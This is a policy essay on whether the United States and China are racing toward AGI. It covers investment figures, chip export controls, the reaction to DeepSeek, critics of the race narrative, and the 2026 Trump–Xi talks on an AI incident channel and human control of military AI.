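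China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its newer policies are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI in research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target for AGI.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the newest five-year plan (2026–2030), published in October 2025, repeat the AI Plus policy and call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial uses. They reserve "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on other countries. This language is also competitive, but it describes a race to adopt AI and rely less on imports.

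### Who in China believes in AGI

Specialists disagree about how seriously China's leaders take AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to it, but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. In July 2025 Xi questioned whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. He would be unlikely to object to this if he expected the first country with AGI to rule the others.

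Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Selina Xu argued in August 2025 that China was far less concerned with surpassing humans than with using the AI it already had. But William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in January 2025 that China was also pursuing AGI without relying on ever larger language models, by building AI into industry and the physical world with state support in the city of Wuhan. If they are right, counting large training runs will miss part of the effort, though one city's programme is weak evidence of what Xi believes.

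China's government mostly wants factories to use AI, but its AI companies are much clearer about wanting to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now certain and would only be a step towards superintelligence, though he was also promoting a cloud business, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. Several Chinese researchers doubt that they will build AGI before the Americans, but they are plainly trying to build it.

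### Who pays

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Capital spending of large technology firms, 2025 | About $410 billion | About $57 billion |
| Government money, 2025 | $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research | About $56 billion for AI equipment and data centres |

The rows measure different things. The private investment figures, from Stanford's AI Index, cover money that investors put into AI companies but not what Google or Alibaba spend on their own data centres. The capital spending figures compare Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft with China's leading internet companies, as estimated by UBS, and include things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Chinese government figure is a Bank of America forecast from June 2025 and covers buildings and machines, whereas the American government figure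 covers research.

The contrast in who pays is too large for these differences to explain. The US government's $3.3 billion was less than 1% of what four companies spent on capital investment. The government also helps in other ways, such as tax breaks on equipment and $39 billion of grants for chip factories under a 2022 law. But when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, the money was to come from private investors. The Pentagon's AI request for 2027 would raise the public share if Congress funded it, which looks unlikely.

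Bank of America expected the Chinese state to provide 400 billion of the 600–700 billion yuan that China would invest in AI in 2025, or roughly 57–67%. Much of the state's money is for long-term investment. A national venture fund announced in March 2025 aims to raise about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) for AI, quantum technology and other fields over 20 years. Planning investments up to 2045 suggests that the government does not expect the contest to be over by 2028.

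American spending looks much more like racing, but it is far from clear that the companies are racing against China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are one another's closest competitors, and if one slowed down, it would lose customers to the other two well before it lost them to DeepSeek. They would probably spend nearly as much even if China had no AI industry.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. A week later, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

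Many of the American moves around the release of DeepSeek's R1 came too early to be responses to it. Trump revoked Biden's safety reporting rules on the day R1 came out. He announced Stargate on 21 January and signed an order on AI dominance on 23 January, and on 24 January Meta announced a plan to invest up to $65 billion, all before the stock market panic. Sam Altman did promise to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would come out around then.

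Other reactions were more clearly responses to DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson note that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results. Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Both companies had commercial reasons to respond, because a free model as good as a paid one threatens any company that sells access.

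The US government's reaction was less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. By August it was allowing the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that national survival depends on these chips.

### Beijing's reaction to American restrictions

China has answered American restrictions with mineral controls and more money for its chipmakers. The third round of its national chip fund, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. But the first round dates from 2014, and in 2015 the *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of making 70% of the country's core components and materials domestically within ten years. The United States did not cut off Huawei until 2019. In Richardson's terms, China had its own reason to build up its chip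 industry, and its reaction to American restrictions added to that.

Pride and industrial policy can also be hard to separate. In July 2025 commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. They may have been insulted, but they also had an interest in protecting Huawei, which makes competing chips.

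In the latest exchange, the American side had domestic motives. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the newest restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration. Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump and Lutnick were also under attack for their ties to Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal, so a strict chip rule in November was useful to them regardless of what China was doing.

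China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but China kept its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States suspended. China may still retaliate, but so far it has behaved like a country bargaining over trade.

### What each will give up for speed

Trump has given up some caution by dropping the federal safety reporting rules, and in September 2026 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He has given up less trade than the race rhetoric suggests, since Nvidia may still apply for licences to sell its H200 chip to China. He also says he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. This may keep jobs and control at home, but it means turning down cheap foreign electricity when many American communities don't want more data centres.

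China has bought few of those H200s. Bessent attributed this in November to China's wish to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The choice is some of the best available evidence that Beijing isn't rushing to build AGI. A government that expected AGI within two years would surely have bought every good chip on offer, while one that expected to compete for decades might refuse them to protect Huawei.

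China's rules for chatbots also slow its companies down. Since August 2023, a company has usually had to pass a security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the public. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules show that Beijing will accept delays to keep control of information. They are mainly about political content, so they show little about its fear of losing control of AI.

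### The critics of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people in the West have greatly overstated the race to AGI. He thinks the story helps companies that want light regulation, and that it may bring about the race it describes.

The American technology industry has repeatedly cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies couldn't use copyrighted works. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of an industry group who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important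 in the race against China".

The argument doesn't always work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Trump began his own campaign against those laws in December.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 follow-up concerns technology firms as power brokers. A few companies own the best American models and most of the computers that run them, and they know more than anyone about what the next model will do. A government that thinks it is racing needs these resources and this knowledge and can't easily replace them, so it has to be careful about upsetting the companies. Their bargaining position improves as the race seems more urgent.

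But the companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic cites the contest with China as a reason to ban chip exports, while Nvidia long cited it as a reason to allow them. Amodei has also asked for a slower pace, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from making it, so showing that Zuckerberg found China a useful argument in 2018 doesn't establish what China was doing then, let alone now.

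Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that one side's advance helps the other. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed that a model could do much better if it spent longer reasoning before it answered. Competitors could then concentrate on an approach they knew would work, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable.

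This fits the measurements fairly well. China's lag has mostly stayed between four and eight months while American models have improved enormously, so Chinese models must have improved at a similar pace. The steady lag doesn't prove that American progress caused Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have good ideas of their own. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, and AI depends on those chip-printing machines.

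Their explanation of how the race could create itself is a version of the security dilemma that starts from a belief in the race. They call this belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that comes true because people act on it. America invests because it thinks China is racing, China sees the investment and invests more, and Americans then take China's response as proof. The missile gap worked a little like this, because American fear of Soviet missiles that did not exist led to the building of real ones.

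If the process were strong, though, it should have had more effect by now. American politicians have talked about beating China for years, yet Beijing is still planning 20-year funds and turning down H200s. Arbel and Tokson also think that laboratories would balance safety and speed better if governments stopped treating AI as a race. They are probably right that the laboratories would lose a convenient excuse, but OpenAI would still have to compete with Google.

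They think an American lead in AI is worth about as much as a lead in any other important industry, and that regulators should therefore weigh costs and benefits as they do for medicines or cars.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

The usual reply to the critics is that a government has to plan for what its rival could do, because intentions are hidden and can change. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. But the critics can cite the same case, because Soviet officials justified the programme partly by their belief that the Americans were cheating too.

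China would find it hard to hide a sudden sprint to superintelligence. It has about a tenth of recent AI compute, so a crash programme would have to take capacity from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, whose customers would notice. Foreign governments could also watch for bulk orders of H200s, companies pooling their data centres under state direction, or a laboratory suddenly exempted from the registration rules. None of these signs would be conclusive, and a smaller project using more efficient methods might show none of them.

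A model's capabilities also matter, whatever the motive for building it. A model that a Chinese company trains to sell cloud services can still find flaws in American software, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If AGI comes out of ordinary commercial research, a Chinese company could build it even if the Politburo is focused on manufacturing.

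That is a good reason for the United States to test Chinese models, protect its own networks and keep watching Beijing. It is a much weaker reason to skip safety tests, because skipping them doesn't make Chinese models any less capable.

### The talks before Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold talks on AI and should improve AI governance for the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

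Bessent and vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. The presidents then met in Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the AI dialogue. Trump said the dialogue wouldn't slow America down. He claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", though most broad tests show a much smaller one, and said he wasn't looking to open up American AI to China.

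Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other. An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test would seem to qualify. But Washington would have to admit the accident to its main rival, possibly before it knew what had happened.

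Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China had presented the talks in May as a way to improve governance for the whole world. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a more modest purpose on 10 November, which was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and compare ways of testing models before release.

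### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on rented compute. Their governments described the results quite differently.

| | American officials | China's written account |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | "Joint guardrails", with no details | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Human control | People must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
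| Military AI | Presented as a main result of the trip | Not mentioned |
| Chip restrictions | Bessent defended the new limits afterwards | Not mentioned |

The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which attributes the remarks about AI to Xi. The American account comes mostly from Trump's press conference and a television interview with Bessent, both on 20 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the military agreement.

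Bessent also described the military agreement in at least three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" SI makes, that SI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. These are very different promises, since a general who approved an offensive but let his drones choose their own targets would keep the last and break the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same problem of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation.

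Biden and Xi set a clearer precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the agreement in writing. The version Bessent described covers much more of warfare, so it would be more valuable if both sides meant it, but also much harder to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

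Trump's "joint guardrails" were a change from September, when he rejected any slowdown. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of super intelligence. But he announced no date or terms for the guardrails, and Bessent said the military understanding wouldn't affect the competition. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage, and American officials have said nearly the same.

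Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of talks was set for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would test both governments' sincerity better than a hotline, because it could delay their own companies' products.

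On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but would insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami later that month. Bessent and He run the AI talks alongside the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.
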